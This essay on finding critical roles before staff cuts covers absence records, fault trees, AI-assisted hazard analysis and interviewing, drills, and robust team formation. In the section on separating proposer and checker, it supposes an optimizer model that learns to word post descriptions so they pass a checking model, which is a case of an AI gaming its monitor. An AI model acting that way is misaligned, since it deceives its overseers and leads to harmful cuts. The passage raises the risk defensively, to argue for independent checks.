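Small average effects are therefore a reason to doubt a method that labels half of all roles critical, but they don't justify dismissing a specific warning about one role. If an operator can explain how a missing order number stops a repair, evidence that most firms recover from most deaths does not refute the explanation.

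### Using the organization's own absences

Every organization has some evidence about its own roles from past holidays, illnesses and parental leave. To use it, the organization should first score the roles without looking at what happened during those absences. It can then list every absence of, say, two weeks or more, and compare the work that depended on each absent person's role before, during and after the absence.

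*The Value of a Chance* (2025) studies baseball teams that temporarily lost a top performer. It selects which teammates to study using data from before the absence. A company should do the same, because looking only at colleagues who stepped in successfully will make it overestimate its backups. The teammates produced more while they had extra chances to play, but their productivity per opportunity did not rise significantly. Someone who issues an order number for the first time may learn more from it than an experienced batter learns from extra turns, but the company should still check that a colleague who covered for someone once can do it again.

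Unexpected absences are usually more informative than holidays, because people tend to go on holiday in quiet weeks and prepare their colleagues first. Danish hospitals also coordinated nurses' leave to avoid the worst shortages. When someone falls ill, the company should check whether the trouble at work began first, since a failing project can cause both the trouble and the illness. The dates are enough for this, so it has no reason to look at diagnoses. It should count the whole absence, not just the hospital stay. Bennedsen and colleagues found that employees who spent four to six days in hospital were away from work for an average of 39 days that year, compared with seven for those who had not been in hospital.

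The results are easy to misread:

| What the records show | What may have happened | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| No problem | Nobody needed the role | Faults, deadlines and emergencies during the absence |
| No problem | The absent person helped by phone | Calls, messages and remote logins |
| No problem | Colleagues postponed the work | The backlog when the person returned |
| A problem | Something else went wrong | Other absences, and the same weeks in other years |

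The water company's records contain an example of the second row. The company appears to have managed with the clerk away on the Sunday of the dosing fault, but only because the operator phoned the clerk at home.

For emergency roles, the company should count the times somebody needed the role while its holder was away, not the days of absence. If the engineer was absent during three dosing faults and the contractor came every time, the call-out's failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Ten such successes would lower that limit to 26%. But ten years of records would cover only about five dosing faults. Using the probabilities in the fault tree, the chance that the engineer was away and the call-out failed in at least one of them is only about 5%.

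A larger organization can test its scores more thoroughly. Suppose it reviews 40 long absences, ten of them from roles it had scored as critical, and finds that work suffered in four of those ten cases and in three of the other 30. The difference between 40% and 10% suggests that the scores have some value. Scores assigned at random would do at least this well about one time in 20, so the organization should repeat the check as more absences occur.

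The three low-scoring roles deserve immediate attention, because an optimizer would have treated them as safe to cut. The organization may find a type of work that its scores systematically miss by asking what went wrong in each case. The six high-scoring roles whose absence caused no trouble are harder to interpret, because some may have good backups and others may not have been needed.

Short absences can also be a poor guide to permanent ones. Colleagues may cope for two weeks by working late, which they could not do for a year. But a company seldom trains a replacement for someone who will soon be back, so a temporary absence can cause disruption that a well-prepared cut would avoid. Employees who never take more than a few days off will not appear in the comparison. The company should list them separately, and may have to arrange an absence to learn what depends on them.

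## How much of the analysis AI can do

Interviewing staff, scoring roles and drawing fault trees take time that an organization planning cuts rarely wants to spend. Language models can already do much of the reading and drafting, but they are far less reliable at judging which failures matter. Even a perfect model could not find a dependency in the records if nobody had recorded it. The best argument for using AI in this work is that organizations could use it to interview every employee about what the records leave out, instead of only the few who fit into a workshop.

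### Reading documents and logs

Software is good at turning a large amount of text into a list. Younus and colleagues describe a system from 2023 that learned to identify types of failure in maintenance records after people had labelled less than a tenth of the records. It scored 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of failures a system finds with the share of its findings that are right. It also cut the time people spent labelling from 52 hours to under ten minutes.

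A language model could read job descriptions, procedures and tickets and list who does which task, much as bus factor tools do for code. Each entry needs a source, or the model may treat missing information as a reason to cut, as the VA contract tool did. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for medical devices that would also suit this list. For every statement, the model cites the document and version it used and lists its assumptions and any doubts. An expert then accepts, edits or rejects the statement and records why. Gangopadhyay and colleagues have not yet evaluated this framework, but a company could adopt the format at little cost.

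### Drafting failures

*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of physicists, engineers and developers asked four language models to suggest ways that a program for automatically planning radiotherapy could fail. Experts had already carried out two failure mode and effects analyses of the program, one of which listed 290 possible failures. The models made 190 suggestions. The team discarded 44 as vague or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 possible failures that the earlier analyses had missed.

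Most of the 79 risks were minor. Only three had a risk priority number above 125, and all three were about people's responsibilities. In one, a user skips a quality check because the software seems to have done it. In another, everybody assumes a colleague will do the checking. In the third, nobody is assigned to check the outlines the software draws on the patient's scan. This result is encouraging, because reorganizations tend to create tasks without an owner. Two groups of users in South Africa found the risks plausible, although they said their own procedures guarded against them.

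The team members had guided the models through several rounds of questions, and one had supplied the program's manual. Models do much worse without such help. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers go through a plant's diagram and ask what would happen if the flow, pressure or another condition departed from the design. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the same diagram with no help. Their worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's, but only 19 to 37% of the scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, of which 6 to 13 would be valid at those rates.

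A draft can therefore look like an expert's work and still be mostly wrong. The cheapest model produced a worksheet for about one US cent, so nearly all the cost is in having experts sort the good rows from the bad. *Safety analysis in the era of large language models* applied STPA to emergency braking and electricity demand. It similarly concluded that ChatGPT may be inadequate without human intervention but could outperform experts if people design the process carefully.

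Missing rows are more dangerous than invalid rows, which waste time. Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering and found that missed rare hazards, generic entries and duplicate entries were recurring problems. A model that misses rare hazards would tend to overlook emergency roles.

A program can make a model's analysis more systematic. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built an STPA tool that creates an empty slot for each way each action could be unsafe. The model must fill every slot or explain why it doesn't apply. A company could create a slot for every combination of a role and an emergency, so that the model has to cover what the clerk does in a dosing fault. But a role missing from the company's list of roles would get no slot.

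Stronger models also miss less. When Tetteh and colleagues had their tool analyse its own design, a weaker pair of models arrived at 12 of the 21 safety principles the researchers were looking for, and a stronger pair, which included Claude Opus 4.8, arrived at 18. The tool's instructions already contained the principles, so this mainly tests whether a model applies what it has been told rather than whether it can discover a hazard.

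### Deciding what matters

In the radiotherapy study, the models also scored the 79 failures. The models' average risk priority number was 110, compared with 36 for the experts, mainly because the models rated the failures as more severe and harder to detect. The models also ranked the failures differently, which matters more than a uniform exaggeration, since that would leave the order unchanged. For a random pair of failures, the models and the experts agreed on which was riskier about 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

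Nair and colleagues call this agreement modest, which overstates it. Teams of experts also disagree with one another, so model error may not explain all of the difference. Still, a company should not rely on a model's scores alone to choose which roles to examine more closely.

Software does better when it has many past scores to learn from. Younus and colleagues cite a system trained on 1,532 recorded failures that predicted experts' risk ratings with precision and recall of roughly 87 to 93%. Few companies could assemble a comparable history of staff cuts, and such a history would include hardly any emergencies.

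The same is true of probabilities. A model can calculate from the leave records how often the water company's engineer is away, but it can only guess how often the clerk's call-out fails, as the company had to. The company should ask the model for a range and the evidence behind it.

### Working with a fault tree

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *JFTA-Bench*, tested whether models can use a fault tree that already exists. The model receives a tree with an average of 140 events and gates, written out as text. It must find every underlying fault by questioning a simulated user, who answers vaguely and at some point takes back an earlier statement. A conversation lasts about 40 turns. The table gives the share of cases in which each model found all the faults:

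| Model | One or two faults | Five or more faults | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 41% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% | 44% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 44% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56% | 31% | 41% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34% | 25% | 29% |

Newer models have since surpassed all five, as well as the models in the radiotherapy and HAZOP studies, so today's best would probably score higher.

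Nearly half of Gemini's mistakes were planning failures, such as repeating a question the user had already answered, and another 13% came from misreading the structure of the tree. Planning failures would be a serious weakness in an interviewer too, because employees also correct themselves halfway through a story.

Wang and colleagues used models to help build the trees in their benchmark, although the benchmark does not measure how well models do this. Experts wrote three trees as examples, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the other 123, and experts reviewed the drafts. A company could divide the work in the same way. Its reviewers should check the AND and OR gates most carefully, because a wrong gate makes the tree show a backup that doesn't exist or omit one that does. Once the tree is right, software can calculate the cut sets and probabilities without a language model.

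### What the records cannot settle

Nearly all this evidence concerns machines, software and medical treatment. *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), the study closest in subject to the water company, is about a portable water production system, which is also equipment. A machine's drawings usually describe what every part is for, but no document does that for a group of people.

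Suppose two water companies have identical records, including one emergency order that the clerk issued three years ago. At one company, the manager also knows how to issue an order number but has never had to. At the other, only the clerk knows. A model that reads only the records must reach the same conclusion about both companies' dependence on the clerk, so it will be wrong about one of them. A more intelligent model would do no better, because the records don't contain the difference. Somebody has to ask the manager or test how the others cope without the clerk.

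A better model is still worth having, since it is more likely to notice the old order and work out what to ask.

### An agent that asks everybody

People who favour a larger role for AI can accept this argument and reply that an AI agent could do the asking. A workshop might hear from eight people in a day, and nobody planning one on dosing faults would think to invite the clerk. An agent could interview 1,000 employees for half an hour each in one week. It could compare their answers with years of logs and follow up with anyone whose account didn't match. If an operator mentioned phoning the clerk one Sunday, the agent could question the clerk that afternoon.

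Process mining could supply some of the questions. This software takes time-stamped entries from a company's systems, such as "order created" and "invoice paid", and reconstructs the route each case took. It can reveal that one person approves every order of a certain kind, or that some orders take a detour that isn't in any procedure. It does not capture phone calls, but the agent can ask whether a call was involved when it finds a detour. Analysts often filter out rare routes to make the map readable, but they should keep them for this purpose, because the emergency order would be among them.

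AI can conduct a competent interview. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned university students to a text chat with either a person or an AI, in which they discussed times they had needed help with their studies. Human and AI interviewers followed the same guide, and the AI could only add follow-up questions to a fixed set of main questions. In a similar amount of time, the AI asked more than twice as many questions as the human interviewers and drew out about 65% more text.

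Guven and colleagues detected no difference in how specific the answers were, but with only 41 interviews they could not rule out a gap of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. They also had to discard the AI's four interviews from the first day, when it repeated questions and once produced long passages of irrelevant text. The model was very small by current standards, so a newer one would probably do better. Because it was small, the researchers could run it on their own computers, and a company could do the same to keep what employees say about each other in-house.

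Larger studies of other kinds of interview also favour AI. In the field experiment *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), job applicants interviewed by an AI voice agent were 12% more likely to get an offer. The agent's interviews were more consistent than the recruiters' and collected more relevant information. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Study finds AI matches humans in conducting job interviews*, 78% of applicants chose the AI when given the option, and about 7% of its interviews had technical problems. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) found that AI interviews about public opinion brought out considerations that a detailed standard questionnaire missed.

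Applicants want an interviewer to learn what they can do, but employees who expect cuts have reasons to exaggerate or stay silent, and they will wonder who reads the transcript. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, cites early evidence that most people are at least as comfortable talking to an AI as to a person, particularly about sensitive topics. But none of these interviews could lead to people losing a job they already had. In the student experiment, only participants talking to the AI skipped questions.

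An agent also has to find the right person. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, ran 864 simulations of companies with 20 to 200 employees, in which a language model played every employee. One employee knew everything about a data table, and parts of this knowledge had spread to others. An agent using GPT-4o mini, another model that has since been overtaken, questioned employees one by one and followed up their referrals.

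In 94.9% of the simulations, the agent's final description mentioned every column in the table. This was easy to achieve, since the agent knew the column names from the start. In companies of 200, it reached the fully informed employee only 14% of the time. It often didn't need to, because it could piece the information together from others. But a singleton's knowledge has not spread, so the agent would have to find that one person. The simulated employees also had no jobs to lose. Zuin and colleagues were starting to use the agent with real employees at Kunumi, a Brazilian company, and reported better documentation in early results.

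Experts may be unable to explain what they know, even if the agent finds them and they want to help. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way around this problem. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert mathematics tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide to dealing with children's mistakes. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 examples of such mistakes, each with a novice's and an expert's reply, and had it write its own guide.

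They then gave one guide or the other to people who had never tutored mathematics, and GPT-4o scored their replies on a ten-point scale. Novices with the experts' guide scored about 0.4 points below the experts, while those with the model's guide scored about the same as the experts. The group with the model's guide did better mainly on how caring the replies were, and the two groups did not differ significantly on usefulness.

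This could work well for a daily job that leaves a record, such as answering customers. It would not work for repairing the dosing equipment, because at one fault every two years, the water company would need 640 years to collect 320 examples.

An agent that interviews everybody would probably still find more than a workshop would, mainly because it would reach people like the clerk. The company would have to follow up the agent's most important findings with a demonstration or a test.

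### Screening a thousand posts

A large organization could use AI to decide which posts people should examine closely. Suppose 20 of its 1,000 posts are critical, and a screening tool flags 80% of these but also 10% of the other 980. These rates are invented, since none of the studies above measured them for staff.

| | Critical | Not critical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
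| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

If examining a post properly takes four hours, examining all of them would take 4,000 hours, and examining only the flagged ones would take 456. Without the tool, the organization would have to examine about 800 randomly chosen posts to find 16 critical ones.

Six out of seven flags are false alarms, so a flag should lead to an examination rather than automatic protection. After a few dozen false alarms in a row, reviewers may start dismissing flags without examining them properly.

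The four missed posts are a bigger problem. Only about one unflagged post in 220 is critical, so the whole group looks safe to cut. The organization also can't tell from the flagged posts how many the tool missed, because its reviewers would confirm the same 16 critical posts if it had missed 40 others instead of 4. To estimate the number, they have to examine some of the unflagged posts as well.

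A small audit of the unflagged posts can easily miss the critical ones. If they examine 100 of the 886 unflagged posts, they have a 38% chance of finding at least one of the four critical posts. If they find none, the group could still contain as many as 24 at 95% confidence, which is more than the tool caught. If they examine 300 and find none, that limit falls to 7. Including the flagged posts, they would then have examined 414, fewer than half of all the posts.

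The reviewers should choose the audited posts at random. If they choose posts that look suspicious, they will tend to rely on the same signs as the tool and repeat its mistakes. When they find a critical post that the tool missed, they should work out why and search for others like it. If the tool missed a clerk whose emergency work left no trace in the tickets, it has probably missed others for the same reason.

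### Keeping the proposer and the checker apart

An optimizer may propose cutting the same critical posts that a screening tool tends to miss. Suppose the tool misses four of the 20 critical posts, and the optimizer proposes cutting five of the 20 because they show little recorded activity. If the tool's misses are unrelated to activity, it will miss one of the five on average and stop the other four cuts. But if the tool relies on the same activity records, it is most likely to miss those five, and all four of its misses may be among them. It would then stop only one harmful cut.

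Using a different company's model as the checker does not solve this if both models read the same tickets and messages. The checker needs other information, such as interviews and the history of absences. It should also get its facts from the original sources. If the optimizer writes the summaries that the checker reads, and its designers tune it to get savings approved, the optimizer may learn to describe posts in ways that pass the check. Tetteh and colleagues list a similar hazard of AI safety tools, a tampered description that steers the analysis.

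Two models can still be better than one. Some of the tools that Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed have one model draft an analysis and another challenge it. But the results need interpretation. When Tetteh and colleagues compared two models' analyses by matching labels, the models appeared to disagree completely because they had used different names for the same controllers. A model that graded the analyses also agreed only weakly with the researchers' rule-based checks, at 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A person should examine any post the two models disagree about, and posts they agree are safe to cut should still be eligible for the random audit.

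The people responsible for the savings should not choose the audit sample or decide what counts as a miss. Somebody has to record which model and data produced each judgement, so that when a cut goes wrong, the organization can find the other posts it cleared in the same way.

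## Testing an absence before making it permanent

A company may still be unsure, after using interviews, records and AI tools, whether anyone else could do a particular person's job. It can often find out by having other people try. The easiest test is to look at what happened the last time the person was on leave, and the most demanding is to stage an emergency without them.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it costs | When to stop |
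|---|---|---|---|
| Review of past leave | Work that stopped, or that a colleague took over | A few hours with the records | The remaining absences include no occasion when anybody needed the role |
| Planned absence, person reachable | Questions that only this person can answer | Almost nothing during ordinary leave | The absence has covered a full cycle of the work |
| Planned absence, no contact | Help the person gives without being asked | Two weeks or more of cover | A real emergency begins, or important work is about to miss its deadline |
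| Tabletop scenario | Steps that nobody present can do, or do in time | About four to eight hours of staff time per scenario | The team reaches a step that nobody can do |
| Live drill | Steps that people wrongly believe they can do | From a day to several days, and some risk of disruption | A real fault occurs, or the drill starts to affect customers |

A company does not have to go through all five. An absence is usually enough for everyday work, but for an emergency role the company should go straight to a scenario or a drill, because an emergency is unlikely to happen during the absence. If a test finds something important that nobody else can do, the company should train a backup or cancel the cut, then repeat the test.

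### Planned absences

If the absent person is reachable, colleagues should try to solve each problem themselves before they call, and write down what they ask. Their notes give the company a list of things only the absent person knows. The list will leave out anything the person does unprompted, such as logging in every evening to release a stuck payment. To find those tasks, the company has to block the person's access.

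Banks already require temporary absences, but to expose fraud rather than hidden dependencies. Most frauds and embezzlements require the wrongdoer's continual presence, so the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996), revised in October 2025, tells banks to keep employees in sensitive positions, such as trading and wire transfer, away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. The employee may not work remotely, a colleague must process their daily work, and the absence must last until all pending transactions have cleared. The FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, also recommends two weeks. According to BankersOnline's *Bankers' Time Off*, FDIC examiners should encourage the board of a bank with a different policy to review it every year.

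An absence exposes both fraud and dependence by making a colleague do the work without help. The rule covers a whole category of posts, so it doesn't single anyone out as a suspect or a candidate for dismissal. But it covers only some of the people a company would want to test. The Federal Reserve tells banks to concentrate on employees who can execute transactions, sign for the bank or access its books. At the water company, that would include the clerk but not the engineer.

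Two weeks may also be too short to test other kinds of work. If the clerk closes the accounts at the end of each month, an absence from the 5th to the 19th won't test whether anyone else can do it.

### Why a quiet absence proves little

Suppose the water company sends its engineer and its clerk away for the same two weeks, with no contact, and nothing goes wrong. Dosing faults occur once every two years on average, so the chance of at least one in those two weeks was:

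1 − e^(−0.5 × 14/365) = 1.9%

If the company thought it 50% likely that nobody else could get the dosing equipment repaired, a quiet fortnight should lower that figure only to 49.5%. The two would have to stay away for about six years to give a 95% chance of at least one fault occurring. If only the clerk is away, the absence would have to last about 30 years for the same chance of a test, because the company needs an emergency order number only about once in ten years.

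With both employees away, the test would also carry a 1.9% risk of harming customers, and the company would learn almost nothing from it. The company should at least agree beforehand to call both employees back as soon as a real alarm sounds.

A simulated fault can show in a day whether anybody else can arrange the repair. Even if a company that depended on the two had a one in ten chance of passing the simulation by luck, a pass would lower the probability of dependence from 50% to 9%.

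Passing one test does not establish how reliable the backup is, because that takes repeated tests. The company could simulate ten faults in a year with drills, but it would have to wait about 20 years for ten real ones.

### Working through a scenario at a table

When a reorganization affects people who would respond to an emergency, HSE recommends a scenario assessment, a structured check that the new organization could cope with foreseeable upsets and accidents. Its example comes from *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (Brabazon and Conlin, 2001), which HSE commissioned after noticing that chemical sites were shrinking their operating teams. The report sets out a method for detecting when a process has too few people to control it. On its *Human factors* web page, HSE calls the report essential guidance for assessing staffing before and after a change.

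A team of five to ten people, including experienced and inexperienced operators from different shifts, spends about 45 minutes on each scenario. The scenarios should include the worst case, incidents that would escalate if nobody intervened, and lesser incidents that create a lot of work. For each one, the team specifies who is controlling the process, who is available to help, where they all are at the start, and what determines how much time they have. The team may need to repeat a scenario for nights and weekends. In trials, operators tended to drift from the scenario to how things generally work, so the session leader has to keep bringing them back.

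The team then answers yes-or-no questions arranged in eight trees, three about detecting the problem and five about diagnosing it and making the plant safe. In the first tree, the team establishes whether the control room is ever empty and, if so, whether the operator could be away for longer than it takes a problem to become unrecoverable. It considers what would happen if the operator fell over outside, how they would learn of an alarm, and whether the pager or siren used to alert them could fail. The arrangement fails if the operator has no way to learn of the alarm, or only an unreliable one without adequate backup. Later questions cover whether helpers could be detained elsewhere, and whether the operator could finish the recovery in time while also phoning the emergency services.

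The staffing plan has to pass every scenario. A suitable scenario for the water company would be a dosing fault at 3 a.m. on a Sunday in the hottest week of the year, with the engineer on holiday and the clerk's post abolished. The plan would fail because nobody could issue the contractor's order number within 24 hours.

Next, the team rates training, teamwork, fatigue and other matters on "ladders" that run from poor practice at the bottom to best practice at the top, with a line marking the lowest acceptable rung. The team starts at the bottom and stops at the first rung the site doesn't fully meet, so good practice higher up cannot compensate for a gap. On the teamwork ladder, sites that rely on on-call staff and assume they will arrive in time are on the second rung from the bottom, which is below the line. Brabazon and Conlin gave the method no total score because a good result in one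 area could hide a bad one in another.

A site that fails the assessment may be able to redistribute tasks, change a procedure or install better equipment instead of adding people. Brabazon and Conlin recommend rating the present arrangements before a staffing change, then revising the plan for the change until it rates at least as well. The site should repeat the assessment within six months of the change.

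The result depends heavily on which scenarios the team chooses. ONR's *Staffing Levels and Task Organisation* (2023) warns that the most serious accident may not be the one that demands the most from staff, since a lesser fault without a clear procedure can require more decisions. The team must also judge how reliable people are, and can easily be too optimistic. On a complex task, failing only once in a thousand attempts would be exceptional. At an industry seminar on the method, one participant called it very subjective and dependent on the auditor.

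*Assessing Longford Gas Plant 1 Staffing Arrangements* (Conlin and O'Meara, 2004) applied the method's six principles to the Esso plant that exploded in 1998, using testimony from the official inquiry. The plant met none of them in full. On one 12-hour shift, the control room operator had received about 8,500 alarms, or one every five seconds. On the morning of the accident, the operator called for help with a heater, and the colleague outside said he would be there in ten minutes, which was too long. To shut the plant down, the operator had to leave the control room and run towards the fire.

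These are serious weaknesses, but Conlin was one of the method's designers, and she and O'Meara knew the outcome. They acknowledge that the inquiry's focus on what went wrong may have made the result worse. They also did not assess the plant as it was before Esso moved its engineers and reduced supervision, so they did not establish whether the method would have identified a problem with those changes.

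### Drills that remove people

Everyone at the table may believe that the manager can issue an order number. A drill makes the manager try.

Google has run drills of this kind since 2006 in a programme called DiRT (Disaster Recovery Testing). According to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*, it began with role-playing and shares the philosophy of chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a working computer system to see whether the rest can cope. Google also does this with people, barring critical staff, experts and leaders from taking part, according to *Weathering the Unexpected* in Communications of the ACM. In 2007 the organizers imagined zombies invading a data centre. Kripa Krishnan, who managed the programme, told Claburn (2013), in *Google Vs. Zombies*, that zombies are "after the people", which makes the problem less about machines.

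In another exercise, Google simulated an earthquake that cut off its headquarters in Mountain View, California. The system for approving internal requests kept working, but everyone who could give the critical approvals was in Mountain View, and only they could change the approvers. Another drill required a data centre to run on generators for a long time, so its staff had to buy a large amount of diesel without the usual approvers. Google had a written procedure for emergency spending, but the staff didn't know where to find it. One employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

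In both cases the equipment worked and the staff lacked somebody's permission, which is exactly the water company's problem when the clerk is away.

Fixing one weakness can reveal another. In Google's first DiRT exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next exercise, more than 100 people found the plan, and Google discovered that the conference line could take only 40 callers.

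These exercises occupy hundreds of employees for several days, and they have caused accidental outages and lost revenue. Google therefore has experts review each test, requires a plan for reversing it, and keeps staff in a command centre who can step in. If a team already knows that its service would fail a test, Google records a failure and leaves the service running. A company can likewise record a failure, without running the test, for a role it knows nobody else can fill.

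The water company needs only a small drill and should never underdose real water. The manager tells an operator that the dosing has failed and that the engineer and the clerk are unavailable. The operator then calls the contractor, whose management has agreed to the exercise but whose dispatcher treats the call as real until a technician is ready to leave. When the dispatcher asks for an order number, perhaps within ten minutes, the company discovers the dependency. After teaching the operators to issue an order number, the company should repeat the drill without notice, preferably on a Sunday.

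### Cutting first and restoring what breaks

Some managers would skip these tests, make the cut, and restore whatever people turn out to need. Elon Musk advocated this approach in engineering in an August 2021 interview, covered in Hot Air's *Elon Musk* (2021). He advised trying very hard to delete each part or step of a process, and said that anyone who never has to add something back isn't deleting enough. He reasoned that people tend to add things in case they need them, and can justify a great many things this way.

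He has a point, and it applies to critical roles too, since the argument for keeping the clerk is also an "in case" argument. For many cuts, his approach is clearly better. Suppose the water company produces 20 weekly reports, and finding out who uses each one would take four hours, or 80 hours in total. It could instead stop sending them and bring back the three that somebody asks for.

Testing an absence works because the harm shows quickly, is tolerable and can be undone. When the cut removes people, the company must also be able to get them back. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk, after letting an estimated 6,300 people go at Twitter, admitted that some of them were good and said he would rehire former staff. But former employees may have found other jobs or no longer trust the company, and some may be impossible to reach, as at the NNSA.

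It can also be hard to tell whether canceled work has resumed. At a Cabinet meeting in February 2025, Musk said DOGE would make mistakes but fix them very quickly. His example was Ebola prevention at the US Agency for International Development, which he said DOGE had "accidentally canceled very briefly" (Michigan Public, 2025). He said the work had resumed immediately, with no interruption. Uganda had an Ebola outbreak at the time. Current and former agency officials said he was wrong, according to Daily Herald's *Musk claims DOGE 'restored' Ebola prevention effort. Officials disagree*.

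Cutting first is least suitable for roles that guard against rare failures. If the water company cuts both the clerk and the engineer, the first year will probably pass without a dosing fault. By Musk's rule, a year in which nothing had to be restored would suggest that the company should cut more. When a fault does occur, rehiring them will not help customers who have already drunk the water.

Longford had only one major catastrophe in 28 years, and it came about five years after the 1993 restructuring. If the normal rate was one in 28 years, the chance of five years without a catastrophe was 84% if the restructuring added no risk, and 59% if it tripled the risk. Esso could therefore have learned little from those five years about whether its changes were safe. The explosion killed two people, stopped most of Victoria's gas supply for two weeks and cost businesses an estimated one billion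 Australian dollars or more, and Esso could not have undone any of this harm by moving the engineers back from Melbourne.

A company that likes Musk's approach can keep much of its speed by cutting the role before dismissing the person. The water company could give the clerk other work for three months, block the clerk's access to the order system, and run the Sunday drill in the first week. If the drill fails, the clerk, who is still on the payroll, can teach the operators that afternoon.

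## Limiting what the optimizer may cut and approving the rest

After the interviews, fault tree and drills, the water company has a lot of information that its optimizer lacks. It can supply this as a table showing who can do each critical task. An entry should count only if the person has done the task recently, in a drill or for real. If nobody knows whether someone can do a task, the company should assume that they can't. Gaps in the table therefore protect the colleagues who have proved they can do the work, unlike gaps in the VA contract tool's data.

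### A price or a rule

The company could have the optimizer add the expected cost of harm to each plan. Suppose the clerk's post costs £30,000 a year and the company values harm to its customers at £1 million. Cutting the post raises the chance of harm from 0.0199 to 0.208 per dosing fault. With one fault every two years, this adds about £94,000 a year in expected harm, so the optimizer keeps the post. If the company valued the harm at £300,000, the added cost would be about £28,000 and the optimizer would cut the post. The decision therefore depends on the fault tree's rough probabilities and on a value for harm that few managers would want to defend in public.

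Alternatively, the company can impose a rule that every critical task must still have somebody to do it when any one person is absent. This needs neither probabilities nor a value for harm. Let xᵢ be 1 if the company keeps person i and 0 if it doesn't, let cᵢ be that person's annual cost, and let aᵢⱼ be 1 if person i can do critical task j and 0 otherwise. The optimizer must then:

- minimize the total cost, Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ
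- while keeping Σᵢ aᵢⱼxᵢ ≥ 2 for every critical task j.

If a task can wait until the absent person returns, a minimum of 1 is enough.

| Critical task | Who can do it now | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Notice low chlorine | Both operators, through the alarm; the analyst, through water tests | 2 |
| Get the dosing equipment repaired | The engineer; the clerk, through the contractor | 2 |
| Maintain the alarm | The engineer | 1 |

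The rule stops the optimizer from cutting the clerk or the engineer. But it would let the company cut the analyst, because two operators would remain, even though that cut makes harm 5.5 times more likely. Both operators rely on the same alarm. The company should therefore count independent ways of doing a task instead of people. The alarm and the laboratory are two such ways, so the analyst has to stay.

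The rule also treats a backup who fails half the time the same as one who fails one time in twenty. A sensible compromise is to use the rule to exclude plans and the price to choose among the rest.

### Teams that can lose members

Computer scientists study the same problem as robust team formation, often for rescue robots. Okimoto, Schwind and colleagues (2015), in *How to Form a Task-Oriented Robust Team*, call a team *k-robust* if it can still do all its tasks after losing any k members. They proved that a team is k-robust exactly when every task has more than k members who can do it, because a task becomes impossible only when the team loses everyone who can do it. Software can therefore check a team by counting how many members can do each task, without testing every possible group of absentees.

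Okimoto and colleagues showed that finding a k-robust team within a budget is NP-complete, which means a computer can check a proposed team quickly, but no known method is guaranteed to find one quickly. Finding a team with no backups is also NP-complete, so requiring backups does not put the problem in a harder class.

Backups can cost a lot, though. Schwind, Demirović and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Robustness in Team Formation*, give the example of an exhibition with a budget of 900 for interpreters. Half the visitors speak Chinese, 40% Japanese and 10% French, and some interpreters speak two of these languages. The organizers consider four teams:

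| Team | Initial cost | Visitors still served after the worst loss of two interpreters | Greatest cost of replacing what was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 330 | None | 330 |
| Recoverable | 350 | 10% | 230 |
| Partially robust | 690 | 90% | 150 |
| Fully robust | 970 | All | 0 |

A fully robust team would exceed the budget. The partially robust team is affordable because it has only one French speaker. An organization could also choose partial robustness by requiring full cover for the tasks that protect lives and less for the others.

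A plan for a recoverable team lets some work stop but limits the cost of restoring it. *Recoverable Team Formation* (Demirović, Schwind and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with clinics in an earthquake zone. A recoverable plan costs 100 in the worst case, including repairs after losing one clinic, while a plan that needs no repairs costs 140. This approach would suit work that can wait a week for a replacement, but not a dosing repair that the company must finish within 24 hours.

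Both compromises are harder to compute than full robustness. To check a partially robust team, software has to find the most damaging loss. For a recoverable team, it also has to find the cheapest repair for each possible loss. In *Algorithms for partially robust team formation*, Schwind, Demirović and colleagues (2023) made the first problem more manageable with an algorithm that starts from an adequate team and keeps improving it. It often came close to the best answer after a few rounds, even on large problems that their earlier algorithm could not solve in an hour.

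All this research assumes that somebody already knows exactly who can do what. In a real organization that is usually the hardest part.

### Checking cuts together

Software can check a finished plan by recalculating the fault tree once. Finding out which posts the optimizer can safely cut together takes much more work. An organization with 1,000 posts has 499,500 pairs of posts and about 166 million groups of three. A person who spent one minute on each pair would need more than four years of full-time work. Software that tested 1,000 groups a second would finish the groups of three in two days but need more than a year for the 41 billion groups of four.

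Minimal cut sets make most of this work unnecessary. A plan can stop a function outright only if it removes everybody in at least one set. The water company's tree has two such sets of people. If the engineer and the clerk both left, nobody could get the dosing equipment repaired, and if the engineer and the analyst both left, nobody would notice a fault. If the fault trees for 1,000 posts produced 400 sets, the optimizer would need only 400 extra constraints, each requiring it to keep at least one member of a set, or two if the function must also survive an absence.

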